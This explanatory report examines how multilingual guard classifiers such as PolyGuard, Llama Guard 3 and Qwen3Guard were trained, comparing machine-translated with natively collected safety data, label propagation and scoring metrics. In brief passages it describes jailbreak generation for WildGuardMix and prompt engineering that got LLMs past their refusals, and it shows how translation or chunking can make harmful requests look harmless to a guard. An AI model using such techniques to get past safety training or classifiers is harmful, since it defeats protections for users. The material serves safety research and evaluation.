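# Translated versus Natively Collected Training Data for Multilingual Guard Classifiers

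## What is a guard classifier, and what counts as translated or native training data?

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that labels text exchanged with an AI chatbot as safe or harmful. Companies run guards alongside the large language models (LLMs) behind their chatbots, and researchers use guards to measure how often an LLM produces harmful text. Developers trained early guards almost entirely on English examples. To cover other languages, they have mostly machine-translated English examples and made less use of text written by speakers of those languages. Researchers disagree about how much this reliance on translation weakens protection for users and makes benchmarks scored by guards less reliable.

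### What goes in and what comes out

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a format that later guards resemble. The input has four parts: a list of harm categories with a description of what each one forbids, an instruction to judge either the user's message (the prompt) or the chatbot's reply (the response), the conversation itself, and the required form of the answer. The guard then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

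Other guards vary the output. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built PolyGuard for 17 languages. It takes a prompt and optionally a response, and also reports whether the response refused the request. Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025) adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which whoever runs the guard can treat as safe or unsafe.

A guard classifier's "safe" or "unsafe" verdict usually comes from a numeric score. In Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, according to its model card, the probability of the first output token serves as the "unsafe" score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. With a higher threshold, the guard flags less content.

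Developers make a guard by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on labeled examples so that it learns to give the right label. To build the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's general-purpose LLM. They took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, generated responses with another Llama model, and had an in-house team label 13,997 prompt-response pairs. They trained the model on three quarters of these pairs, in roughly a single pass. A guard's ability to classify Thai or Hausa text therefore depends on both general pretraining, which teaches it the language, and the labeled examples, which teach it what counts as harmful. All of the first Llama Guard's labeled examples were in English, and its developers would not guarantee adequate performance in other languages.

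That line depends on the harm policy, the set of rules and categories that define what counts as harmful in a dataset or model. Policies can differ substantially even when they all use the word "unsafe". Under the original Llama Guard policy, a kind reply to someone who expresses an intent to self-harm is a violation if it does not point to health resources. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive falsehoods, and Llama Guard 3 has one for specialized financial, medical or legal advice. Meta warns that any guard should do better on test data whose policy matches its own.

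People within one country can also disagree about a policy. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to label text about Southeast Asian taboos. Some thought criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe, and others thought it was unsafe. The researchers added a "sensitive" label for such cases, but existing guards can produce only two labels, so they counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful.

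### Filter and grader

Guards were originally built for live filtering. They check the user's prompt before it reaches the LLM, or the reply before it reaches the user. One version of Qwen3Guard checks a reply token by token as the LLM generates it.

A guard's other job is to grade LLMs on a benchmark. A researcher sends the benchmark's prompts to the LLMs, runs the guard over their replies and reports the share it flags. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for example, used a single guard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, to judge every reply in a comparison of English, translated and culturally localized prompts. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in 12 languages, first checked whether the LLM had refused, then passed the replies that were not refusals to several moderation models, including Llama Guard 3.

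A filter that misses a harmful reply exposes one user to it, while a grader that makes the same mistake records the reply as safe, and nothing in the final score shows the error. If a grader overlooks more harm in Bengali than in English, every LLM it grades will look safer in Bengali than it really is.

### How researchers score a guard

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. The table applies these measures to two imaginary guards, one that separates harmful from harmless items reasonably well and one that flags everything.

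| Test set | Guard | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Safe, flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful, 800 safe | Discriminating | 160 | 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 200 harmful, 800 safe | Flags everything | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 200 harmful only | Discriminating | 160 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 200 harmful only | Flags everything | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

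The guard that flags everything scores badly on the mixed test set, as it should. If the safe items are removed, no guard can raise a false alarm, so any guard that flags at least one item has a precision of 1. F1 then depends only on recall, and the guard that flags everything gets a perfect score. Several safety test sets contain only harmful items. Kumar and colleagues report plain recall on one such collection, which at least makes the limitation visible.

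A milder version of the problem affects any test set made up mostly of harmful items. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Polish test set of 700 harmful and 200 safe items and scores models on it with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and safe classes. GPT-4.1-nano, shown one example per category, got 0.437, no better than a rule that always answers "unsafe". That rule would score 0.875 on F1 for the harmful class alone.

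All of these numbers depend on where the threshold sits. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not, because it summarizes precision at each level of recall across all thresholds. The two kinds of score can differ widely. In *SEA-Guard* (2026), Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety averaged an F1 of only 27.9 out of 100 on prompts that annotators had written in Southeast Asian languages, but an area-under-the-curve score of 83.1. It ranked harmful prompts above safe ones fairly well but flagged very few of the harmful ones. A company that can adjust the threshold can fix this, but a user who has to use the default setting gets the low F1. AUPRC is not informative on a test set of only harmful examples either, because precision is 1 at every threshold and the area is therefore always 1.

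A score also depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. An in-distribution benchmark is a test set drawn from the same source as a model's training data, or made by the same process. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a held-out quarter of their examples, so the prompts, annotators and harm policy all matched those of the training data. Its AUPRC for prompts was 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service. On OpenAI's own moderation test set, OpenAI scored slightly higher, with 0.856 against Llama Guard's 0.847. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that neither had trained on, Llama Guard led by 0.626 to 0.588, a much smaller margin than on its own test set.

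### Three questions inside "translated or native"

The terms "translated" and "native" each combine three properties of a dataset that can vary separately: who first wrote the text and in what language, where the scenario comes from, and who labeled the text and what language they read it in.

In a hypothetical example, an English prompt asks for a text message that impersonates the IRS, the US tax agency, to collect people's Social Security numbers. An American annotator has labeled the prompt harmful. A developer now wants training data in Swahili for users in Kenya.

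| Kind of data | What the example becomes | Who first wrote the words | Where the scenario comes from | Usual source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | The same request in Swahili, IRS included | An English speaker | United States | The English original |
| Corrected translation | The same request, after a Swahili speaker repairs the phrasing | An English speaker | United States | The English original, sometimes with a recheck |
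| Culturally adapted translation | The message now poses as the Kenya Revenue Authority and asks for a tax PIN | An English speaker | An American plot with Kenyan names | The English original, sometimes with a recheck |
| Synthetic text in Swahili | An LLM writes a request for a fake notice from M-Pesa, the mobile-money service | An LLM, in Swahili | Whatever the LLM associates with Kenya | Other LLMs, sometimes people |
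| Chat log | A user mixes Swahili and English to ask for a text claiming that money went to the wrong number | A Kenyan user | The user's own life | An LLM or an annotator, afterwards |
| Prompt by a native speaker | A paid annotator in Nairobi writes a request about a fake fertilizer subsidy | The annotator, in Swahili | Kenya, as the annotator imagines its scams | Native speakers |

Only the chat log and the annotator's prompt are natively collected data, meaning that speakers of the target language first wrote them in that language. The LLM's Swahili prompt counts as synthetic because it was neither translated nor written by a Swahili speaker. Data is locally grounded if it is about local people, customs, laws or events, so any row with a Kenyan scenario can be locally grounded, whatever language the example was first written in.

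Label propagation means giving a translated example the same label as its English original. Kumar and colleagues did this for the translated part of PolyGuard's data. It avoids judging each example again in every language, but it assumes that the translation preserved whatever made the text harmful and that people in both language communities have the same threshold for harm.

A dataset can be translated in some respects and native in others. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages. An LLM, Grok 3, wrote country-specific scenarios and prompts in English, and three native speakers from each country labeled every prompt as safe or unsafe. Google's translation service then produced the African-language versions, which annotators checked and corrected. The text is therefore synthetic and translated, but the scenarios are local and the labels come from native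 speakers.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used no translation. LLMs extracted rules from regional AI regulations in their original languages and wrote test items directly in those languages. A panel of five LLMs then labeled the items, and at least four had to agree. Human annotators matched those labels 81.6% of the time on average. For PL-Guard, LLMs wrote the Polish prompts and answers, Llama Guard proposed the labels, and Polish annotators reviewed them. Readers could fairly call any of these datasets "native" or "not native", depending on which criterion they use.

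Even text that people wrote spontaneously may have been filtered by a guard classifier. Ning and colleagues gathered native material from forums and social media, then used Llama Guard 3 and a second moderation model to select the harmful content. Harmful content in Thai or Hungarian that those models failed to detect was less likely to enter the benchmark.

Specialists also find the distinction hard to apply. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and classed 25 as hybrids, 8 as fully native-authored, 2 as fully translated and 2 as fully synthetic. When they independently scored a sample of 12 for how native the data was, their agreement was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tightened the definitions afterwards.

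### Why developers translate, and what critics say

The most obvious reason to translate training data is that multilingual safety datasets are scarce, and Qwen gives this as its reason for translating Qwen3Guard's examples. Large labeled datasets exist in English, and a translation system can turn one of them into datasets in many other languages. *CREST* (2025) translated its training data into only 13 widely used languages, one or two from each cluster of similar languages, and relied on the similarity within clusters to cover 100.

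Translation also costs less. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that two rounds of professional proofreading cost 3,000 US dollars for XSafety, an early ten-language benchmark translated with Google Translate. Mustafa and Wu report that AfriHate, a native-annotated hate speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. Translation also has a scientific advantage that its critics tend to overlook. Because every language gets the same item, a drop in a guard's score is easier to attribute to the language rather than to a change of topic. Tasawong and colleagues argue that a Southeast Asian benchmark must be natively authored, but they still built one of their three subsets from corrected translations for this kind of comparison.

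One objection to translated benchmarks is that they "inherit the harm structure of their English source," as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) puts it, so they miss any harm the source left out. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesian and related local languages, includes examples of such harms. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes it as covering regional separatism, supernatural claims and misinterpretation of Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy. The XSafety researchers acknowledged that their own translated sentences might not represent harm in the cultures concerned.

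Another objection is that translation leaves regular traces in vocabulary and structure, known as translationese. Zhao and colleagues also argue that it often loses expressions on which a safety judgment depends. Cultural adaptation only partly addresses the objection about scenarios. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapted English examples before translating them, but Mustafa and Wu object that in practice this meant replacing references, such as a US Social Security number with India's Aadhaar number, while the underlying idea of harm stayed Western. A native speaker can correct a translated sentence so that it reads naturally, but it may still be about a US institution such as the IRS.

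Native collection also has weaknesses. AraSafe gathered 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. In some of AfriHate's languages, the hate speech class has fewer than 200 examples, which is little data for training or testing a guard.

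## What were PolyGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard trained on?

PolyGuard's training data consists mostly of English examples machine-translated into 16 other languages, plus a smaller set of real chatbot conversations. Almost half of Qwen3Guard's data is in Chinese or English, and most of the rest is probably translated. Meta has published too little about Llama Guard 3 to tell whether its non-English examples were translated or originally written in those languages.

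These differences matter when researchers run several guards on the same text. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 4, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard against human labels on Arabic chatbot replies before choosing one as a grader. PolyGuard's Arabic data is largely machine-translated. Qwen3Guard's data is 4.7% Arabic, and much of that is probably translated too. Arabic is not on Llama Guard 4's list of supported languages.

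### PolyGuard

Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on PolyGuardMix, a dataset of 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million come from WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset. The other 0.43 million come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. PolyGuardMix covers 17 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai.

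The researchers describe all 1.47 million as machine-translated, but the figure almost certainly includes the English originals. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports 86,759 items in the training portion of WildGuardMix. Multiplying by 17 gives 1,474,903, which matches the stated total, while multiplying by 16, for the languages other than English, gives only 1,388,144. The test set built from WildGuardMix follows the same pattern. Multiplying its 1,725 English items by 17 gives 29,325, and the version Kumar and colleagues released has 29.3 thousand rows. So about 1.39 million examples, or 73% of PolyGuardMix, are translations.

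Most of the English text behind those translations came from LLMs. By Rao and colleagues' itemized counts, 75,380 of the 86,759 items (87%) are synthetic. The researchers generated harmful prompts for 13 kinds of harm, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. They had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that look harmful or touch on sensitive topics. They then used an automated procedure to turn some of these prompts into jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a chatbot's safety training. The procedure rewrote each prompt using two to seven tricks drawn at random from a pool extracted from real chat logs. The researchers also sent prompts to several LLMs with an added instruction to comply or refuse, to get matching pairs of replies.

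People wrote the prompts in the remaining 13%. Of these, 9,491 came from older safety datasets written by annotators, and 1,888 came from the same two chat collections that PolyGuard's developers later used directly.

The table below combines these counts. It assumes that every English item was translated into all 16 languages, as the totals suggest.

| Part of PolyGuardMix | Approximate size | Share | Who first wrote the prompts |
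|---|---|---|---|
| Translations of synthetic English examples | 1,206,000 | 63% | LLMs |
| Translations of annotators' English prompts | 152,000 | 8% | Annotators |
| Translations of prompts from chat logs | 30,000 | 2% | Chatbot users |
| English originals of all the above | 87,000 | 5% | Mostly LLMs |
| Chat logs used directly | 430,000 | 23% | Chatbot users |

Nearly two thirds of PolyGuardMix is therefore both synthetic and translated. A typical Thai example is a request that an LLM wrote in English and a translation model put into Thai. This complicates any comparison between the translated part and the chat logs, because they differ in whether a person wrote the prompt as well as in whether it was translated.

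#### How the examples were translated

To keep costs down, Kumar and colleagues translated the training data with two freely available models. They used TowerInstruct-7B, an LLM specialized in translation, for the nine languages it supports: Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. For Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Swedish and Thai, they used NLLB-3.3B, a translation model that covers more languages. When they tried TowerInstruct on Hindi, which it does not support, GPT-4o rated 1,691 of 1,725 translated prompts as bad.

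Translation models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers translated the source text in separate chunks and joined the results. A model translating one chunk has no access to the others. Suppose a long jailbreak introduces a fictional chemist in its opening lines and asks for "her recipe" several paragraphs later. If the two passages fall into different chunks, the model may translate "recipe" as a cooking term, making the request look less harmful than the original.

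Relying on translation also limited the languages PolyGuard could cover. Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, because they lacked models good enough to extend their method to those languages.

#### How the examples were labeled

WildGuardMix already had labels for whether a prompt or response was harmful. GPT-4 had checked the labels on much of the synthetic data, and Rao and colleagues audited its judgments by having people label 500 items. Its judgments matched the human majority on 92% of items for prompt harm, 95% for refusals and 82% for response harm. For prompts taken from real chats, the researchers used labels from OpenAI's moderation service.

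Kumar and colleagues adopted Llama Guard 3's list of harm categories. They had Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o label the English examples, and resolved conflicts using the existing WildGuardMix labels and another LLM, Llama 3.1 405B. All the LLM judges received the same instructions as Llama Guard 3. Llama 3.1 405B tended to flag content, so the final labels contain more violations than either Llama Guard 3 or GPT-4o had found alone.

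The researchers then copied these labels to the translations. If the judges wrongly marked a harmless English chemistry question as harmful, PolyGuardMix would contain 17 mislabeled examples instead of one. The error would be the same in every language, so comparing languages would not expose it. People checked only 50 items per language, in a separate study of translation quality and labels.

GPT-4o was the only judge for the chat logs. The researchers left out Llama Guard 3 because it "performs poorly on multilingual samples," though other researchers, including the LinguaSafe team, have relied on it for multilingual text.

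#### What is known about the chat logs

The only natively collected text in PolyGuardMix is the user prompts in the chat logs. The replies in those logs don't qualify because an LLM wrote them.

Kumar and colleagues do not report how many conversations are in each language. English is one of the 17 languages, so the 0.43 million may include many English chats. Native data in the other 16 languages therefore makes up at most 23% of the whole dataset, and possibly much less. A company that wants to filter Czech text cannot tell from the paper whether PolyGuard's data includes a hundred real Czech conversations or ten thousand, but it could check the dataset itself, because Kumar and colleagues have put all 1.91 million rows online.

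The most common harm categories are non-violent crimes and hate in the WildGuardMix portion, but sex crimes and sexual content in the logs. A guard trained only on the logs would therefore learn from a different mix of harms as well as more natural text.

### Llama Guard 3 and its successor

Meta's model card describes Llama Guard 3's training data in two paragraphs, one of which is about search tools and code. The English data builds on the data used for the first Llama Guard. It includes prompts from the same Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, and responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3. WildGuardMix also includes HH-RLHF prompts, so PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 may share some training prompts.

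For other languages, Meta reports collecting "additional human and synthetically generated data" consisting of conversations between people and AI, some with several turns. To reduce false alarms, it also added harmless prompts and responses in several languages, choosing prompts that LLMs would probably refuse. The supported languages are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The card does not give the dataset's size, the number of examples in each language or the proportion written by people.

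The card does not mention translation either, and its wording is ambiguous. "Human" data in Thai could be prompts that Thai speakers wrote from scratch, or English prompts that professional translators translated into Thai. "Synthetically generated" data could be text that an LLM wrote directly in Thai, or LLM-written English text that was machine-translated. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for the wider Llama Guard 3 family, adds only that the models are multilingual for text-only prompts, and refers readers to the individual cards for details.

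Meta's work on its chat models offers some indirect evidence. When Meta fine-tuned the Llama 3 chat models in the same seven non-English languages, it tried to avoid machine-translated text because it was worried about translationese and about exposing the models only to tasks rooted in English-speaking culture. It made one exception, for mathematical reasoning problems, because their simple language translated well. Meta also found that safety training in English did not carry over readily to other languages, and concluded that it needed high-quality safety data in each one. Some of the data it collected for the chat models' safety training was then used to train Llama Guard 3.

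This makes it less likely that Llama Guard 3 relied heavily on machine translation, but does not rule it out. The policy against translated text applied to the chat models' general multilingual training, and Meta has not said whether it also applied to the guard. Meta's multilingual safety benchmarks combined prompts by native speakers with some translations from English, so Meta did not avoid translated safety data altogether. The published evidence is not enough to class Llama Guard 3's non-English data as native or translated.

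Meta used prompt engineering to get LLMs to answer harmful prompts that they would otherwise refuse, and had Llama 3 label the replies. Human annotators and Llama 3 then helped clean the dataset. Labeling users' prompts was much harder than labeling responses, and human labels were slightly better, especially in borderline cases. Meta does not say whether the people who labeled Hindi or Thai text were native speakers.

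Meta disclosed somewhat more about the training data for Llama Guard 4, the 2025 successor. According to its model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta reused data from two Llama Guard 3 models and added multilingual data "both written by expert human annotators and translated from English." This description covers only the added data and does not explain the origin of the reused data. The card also does not give the proportion of translated text or say whether people or machines translated it.

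Performance in languages other than English did not visibly improve with the added data. On Meta's internal test of chatbot replies, Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of harmful content across the seven non-English languages, two percentage points less than Llama Guard 3. Its F1 in those languages was unchanged at 51%, while its English F1 rose eight points to 61%. Meta also changed the underlying model and added image data, so these results don't show what effect the multilingual examples had on their own.

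Others can also make a vague disclosure sound better when they repeat it. Abdelnasser and colleagues describe the translated part of Llama Guard 4's data as "high-quality," but Meta makes no claim about translation quality in its model card.

### Qwen3Guard

Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, 41% of them prompts and 59% responses. Some of the data is human-annotated and some is synthetic, but Qwen does not give the proportions.

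To create synthetic prompts, Qwen divided its harm policy into narrow topics, collected a few example prompts for each and had LLMs write more like them. Some prompts had to include particular keywords, such as "TNT" or "black powder" in prompts about explosives. Qwen also generated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake," so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

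People wrote some of the responses, and LLMs wrote others. Chatbots with safety training rarely produce harmful replies, so Qwen generated many of the harmful ones with base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. It also collected the written-out reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

Unlike Meta, Qwen published a breakdown by language. The example counts below are calculated from its percentages.

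| Language | Share of examples | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.6% | 317,000 |
| English | 21.9% | 261,000 |
| Korean | 9.9% | 118,000 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 64,000 |
| Russian | 5.4% | 64,000 |
| Japanese | 4.8% | 57,000 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 56,000 |
| German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Thai | 2.5–3.0% each | 30,000–36,000 each |
| All others | 4.6% | 55,000 |

Qwen gives a total of 5.64% for "others", but this appears to be an arithmetic error. Its figures for prompts (3.06%) and responses (1.58%) in those languages add up to 4.64%, which brings the whole breakdown to 100%.

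#### How much is translated?

Qwen used its own translation system, Qwen-MT, to translate "the original content into 15 additional languages." Qwen does not identify the original languages, but they are most likely Chinese and English, which have by far the largest shares of the data. If so, Qwen3Guard has training data in 17 languages, 13 of which are named in the breakdown. The other four would average about 14,000 examples each, less than half as many as Thai.

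On this reading, up to 51% of the dataset could be translations into the 15 additional languages, or less if some examples in those languages are native. The uneven shares may be a sign that some are. Six languages have between 2.5% and 3.0% each, roughly as expected if Qwen translated the same examples into all of them. Korean has more than three times as much, either because Qwen translated more examples into Korean or because it had Korean data from another source.

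Qwen checked the translations by looking for mixed languages, having an LLM judge them, and manually reviewing a random sample. Its description of these checks does not include an error rate or the number of translations rejected.

#### How Qwen models produced the labels

Qwen had several of its own models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge the examples that had no labels. It combined their verdicts by voting, using a small set of human-labeled examples as a reference. The combined verdicts reached an F1 above 0.9 on human-labeled validation data. Qwen does not report F1 for each language, so it is unclear whether the labels are much less accurate in, for example, Thai than in Chinese.

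Qwen then revised the labels in two stages. First, to identify controversial examples, it split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half. Each pair of models classified the other half, and Qwen labeled an example "controversial" if the strict and lenient classifications differed. Second, Qwen split the data again and used models trained on one part to correct labels in the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher model.

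PolyGuard gave translations the labels of their originals. Qwen does not say whether it began the same way, but it applied the later stages to the whole training set, so its models presumably classified the translated text itself. That could have corrected the label when a translation lost the harmful part of a request. Any correction would still depend on how well the models identified harm in that language, and Qwen does not report having native speakers recheck the results.

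#### What support for 119 languages means

Qwen says that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. If the estimate of 17 languages is right, about 100 of them had no examples in the guard's safety training. In those languages, Qwen3Guard would have to combine what its base model, Qwen3, learned in general pretraining with safety judgments learned in other languages.

Such transfer can work, and Qwen credits the base model for good results in languages with limited training coverage, but its evidence does not cover all 119 languages. The broader of its two multilingual tests, RTP-LX, is a set of toxic and harmless prompts in 40 languages. On the 30 that Qwen groups as "others," the largest version of Qwen3Guard had an average F1 of 83.9 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe, compared with 92.1 in English. When they counted as safe, its average F1 was 43.9, compared with 74.8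 in English.

Even these results do not isolate transfer to languages without safety training data. Only ten languages have separate scores, and German, Portuguese and Thai are not among them. If RTP-LX includes those languages, their scores are averaged into "others", even though Qwen3Guard was trained on tens of thousands of examples in each. A fairer test would score languages with safety training data separately from those without it.

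### Shared origins and missing information

The three guards are not fully independent, even though they come from different developers. Kumar and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to help label PolyGuard's English examples, then copied those labels to the translations. If PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 both classify a reply as safe, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two guards with unrelated training, because both could be making the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues also built the main version of PolyGuard by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller relative of one of the models that labeled Qwen3Guard's data.

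PolyGuard's data is public, so outside researchers could fill gaps in its disclosure by identifying the language of each chat log or having native speakers recheck a sample of labels. For the other guards, the developers would have to provide the missing information. Even a count of how many examples in each language were translated, synthetic or written by native speakers would answer most of the open questions.

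| Guard | Origin of the text | Origin of the labels | Languages with training data | Size | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | About 73% machine translations from English, 5% English originals and 23% chat logs | For English, Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o, existing labels and Llama 3.1 405B; copied to translations; GPT-4o alone for chat logs | 17 | 1.91 million | Language mix of the chat logs, though the public data would allow a count |
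| Llama Guard 3 | Llama responses to English HH-RLHF prompts; human and synthetic conversations in other languages | Human annotators and Llama 3 | 8 | Undisclosed | Any use of translation; amount per language; human and synthetic shares |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard 3 data, plus multilingual examples written by experts or translated from English | Undisclosed for the added data | At least the 8 for Llama Guard 3 | Undisclosed | Translated share; translation method; amount per language |
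| Qwen3Guard | Human-annotated and synthetic examples; Qwen-MT translations into 15 languages | Some human labels; votes by Qwen models, followed by automated relabeling | 13 named, probably 17 in total | More than 1.19 million | Original languages; translated and human-annotated shares; names of the remaining languages |

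## What does translation change in a safety example and its label?

Label propagation assumes that a translated example should have the same label as its English source. Let x be an English example, T(x) its translation, and y(t) the label that speakers of text t's language would give it under the harm policy. The guard trains on the pair (T(x), y(x)), which is correct only if y(T(x)) = y(x).

*PolyGuard* (Kumar and colleagues) relies on this assumption for all its translations, though it acknowledges that mistranslation can change how toxic a text is. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) states the same assumption explicitly, but it also uses an LLM to recheck each translated example.

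The equation can fail even if the translation is perfect, because American and Thai readers may judge the same joke about a king differently. Even if the equation holds for every example in a dataset, a guard trained on that dataset can still perform poorly. The translated sentences may be worded unlike anything speakers of the language would write, and the dataset may omit local harms that no English example covered.

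| Fault | Example | Would rechecking the labels reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The label no longer fits | "Hot-wire a car" becomes "warm a car" but keeps its harmful label | Yes |
| The wording is unnatural | A threat appears in formal written Thai, while real users would write it in slang | No, because the label is correct |
| The harm is missing | The English dataset has no requests to forge a Kenyan land title | No, because there is no example to check |

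### How translation removes or adds harm

Slang and euphemisms are easy to mistranslate because readers can't work out their meaning from the individual words. If "snow" means cocaine, a literal translation of "Where can I buy snow?" is harmless in most languages.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found translation problems in MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 English prompts with human translations into nine other languages. Native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, together 11% of the translations. One translation changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car", and another changed "roofie a drink" (drug it) to "steal a drink".

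A guard trained on the car example with its original label would learn to flag a harmless request. The drink example still describes wrongdoing, so the label "harmful" might still be correct, but the harm category would be wrong.

Accurate translations can also make a request seem less threatening. The native speakers examined 30 translations that they had rated perfect but that were unusually likely to get unsafe answers from chatbots. In 12, they found a concept foreign to the culture or a change in how the request came across. Five of the 12 seemed less threatening, less specific, or different in formality.

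These problems may have less effect than the examples suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 chatbot configurations and found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much safety on a particular prompt differed between English and another language. However, they tested whether chatbots answered the prompts safely; they did not train guards on them. Translation errors could matter more in training, because one mistranslated prompt affects only one of a chatbot's answers but may cause a guard trained on it to misclassify many similar prompts.

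An LLM translator with safety training may refuse to translate a harmful request, or may tone it down. If the developer saves the refusal as the translation, the dataset will contain a harmless text labeled harmful. If the developer discards it, the dataset loses some of the most explicit examples in that language. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate PolyGuard's test set, and Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for their training data. Neither team reports a refusal rate, so it is unclear how common this was.

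#### How often translation adds toxic language

Researchers know more about toxic language that translation adds. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) measured it for NLLB-3.3B, the model that later translated PolyGuard's training data into seven languages. They translated 472,991 English sentences about different kinds of people, such as "I am a disabled parent," into 164 languages and searched the translations for words on a list of toxic terms in each language. The search found no toxic terms in the English originals.

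The share of translations with a toxic term ranged from 0% to 5% across languages and averaged 0.36%. It was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The upper limit partly reflects the method. The researchers excluded languages with rates above 5% because they considered those languages' word lists faulty.

Some of the additions were mistranslations. "Gangly" became a Catalan word meaning "bastard", and "queer" became a Spanish slur. Others had no source in the original. In a French translation of "I love being chubby," the model added a vulgar word for female genitals. A guard trained on such a sentence with its original safe label would learn to label the insult safe.

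Native-speaking linguists checked the matches in eight languages. They confirmed all 1,827 in Spanish (0.39% of the sentences) and all but one of the 898 in French. However, they rejected 29 of the 49 in Simplified Chinese because the word was not toxic in context.

The average error rate was 0.36%, but it was 1.5% for sentences about sexual orientation and 0.7% for those about gender and sex. Harmless sentences about groups often targeted by hate speech were therefore among the most likely to gain a slur in translation. Training a guard on such sentences as safe examples is necessary to keep it from classifying every mention of a gay person as hateful.

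Choosing a translation model with good general quality scores may not reduce added toxicity much. Costa-jussà and colleagues found almost no correlation across languages between added toxicity and translation quality (−0.06), although they measured quality on a different set of more formal sentences. Filtering the translation model's training data was more effective. Removing sentence pairs in which only the translation was toxic cut toxic matches in Spanish from 2,320 to 247, with little change in quality.

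The figures do not give an error rate for guard training data. The English sentences were short and contained no listed toxic words, while safety datasets contain many threats, insults and jailbreaks. The study did not count toxicity that translation removed. It also left out Hindi, Japanese and Thai, three of the seven languages that NLLB translated for PolyGuard.

### How many labels survived in PolyGuard and MrGuard

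Kumar and colleagues had 191 paid participants, recruited online through Prolific, check their translations. For each of the 16 languages other than English, they sampled 50 prompts and responses. Three annotators rated each translation from 0 to 100 and labeled both the English text and the translation as harmful or safe.

The average translation score was 81.15. The researchers measured label agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.46 between annotators and 0.94 between the majority label for the English text and the majority label for its translation.

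The lower figure shows that people often disagreed about what was harmful, about as much on the English texts as on the translations. The higher figure suggests that translation rarely changed the majority's verdict. If half of 50 texts are harmful, one changed verdict gives an alpha of 0.96 and two give 0.92. Most languages had values close to these, and French, Spanish and Swedish had 1.0. Japanese was the exception at 0.76, which corresponds to about six changed verdicts. The total across languages is roughly 23 changes among 800 texts, or 3%.

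The true rate could well be higher, because the same people judged both texts. Someone who has just marked an English request as harmful is likely to read the translation with that verdict in mind, and can use the English to fill in whatever the translation lost, whereas a user or guard would see only "warm a car". Using the same annotators does, however, keep differences between annotators from being mistaken for effects of translation.

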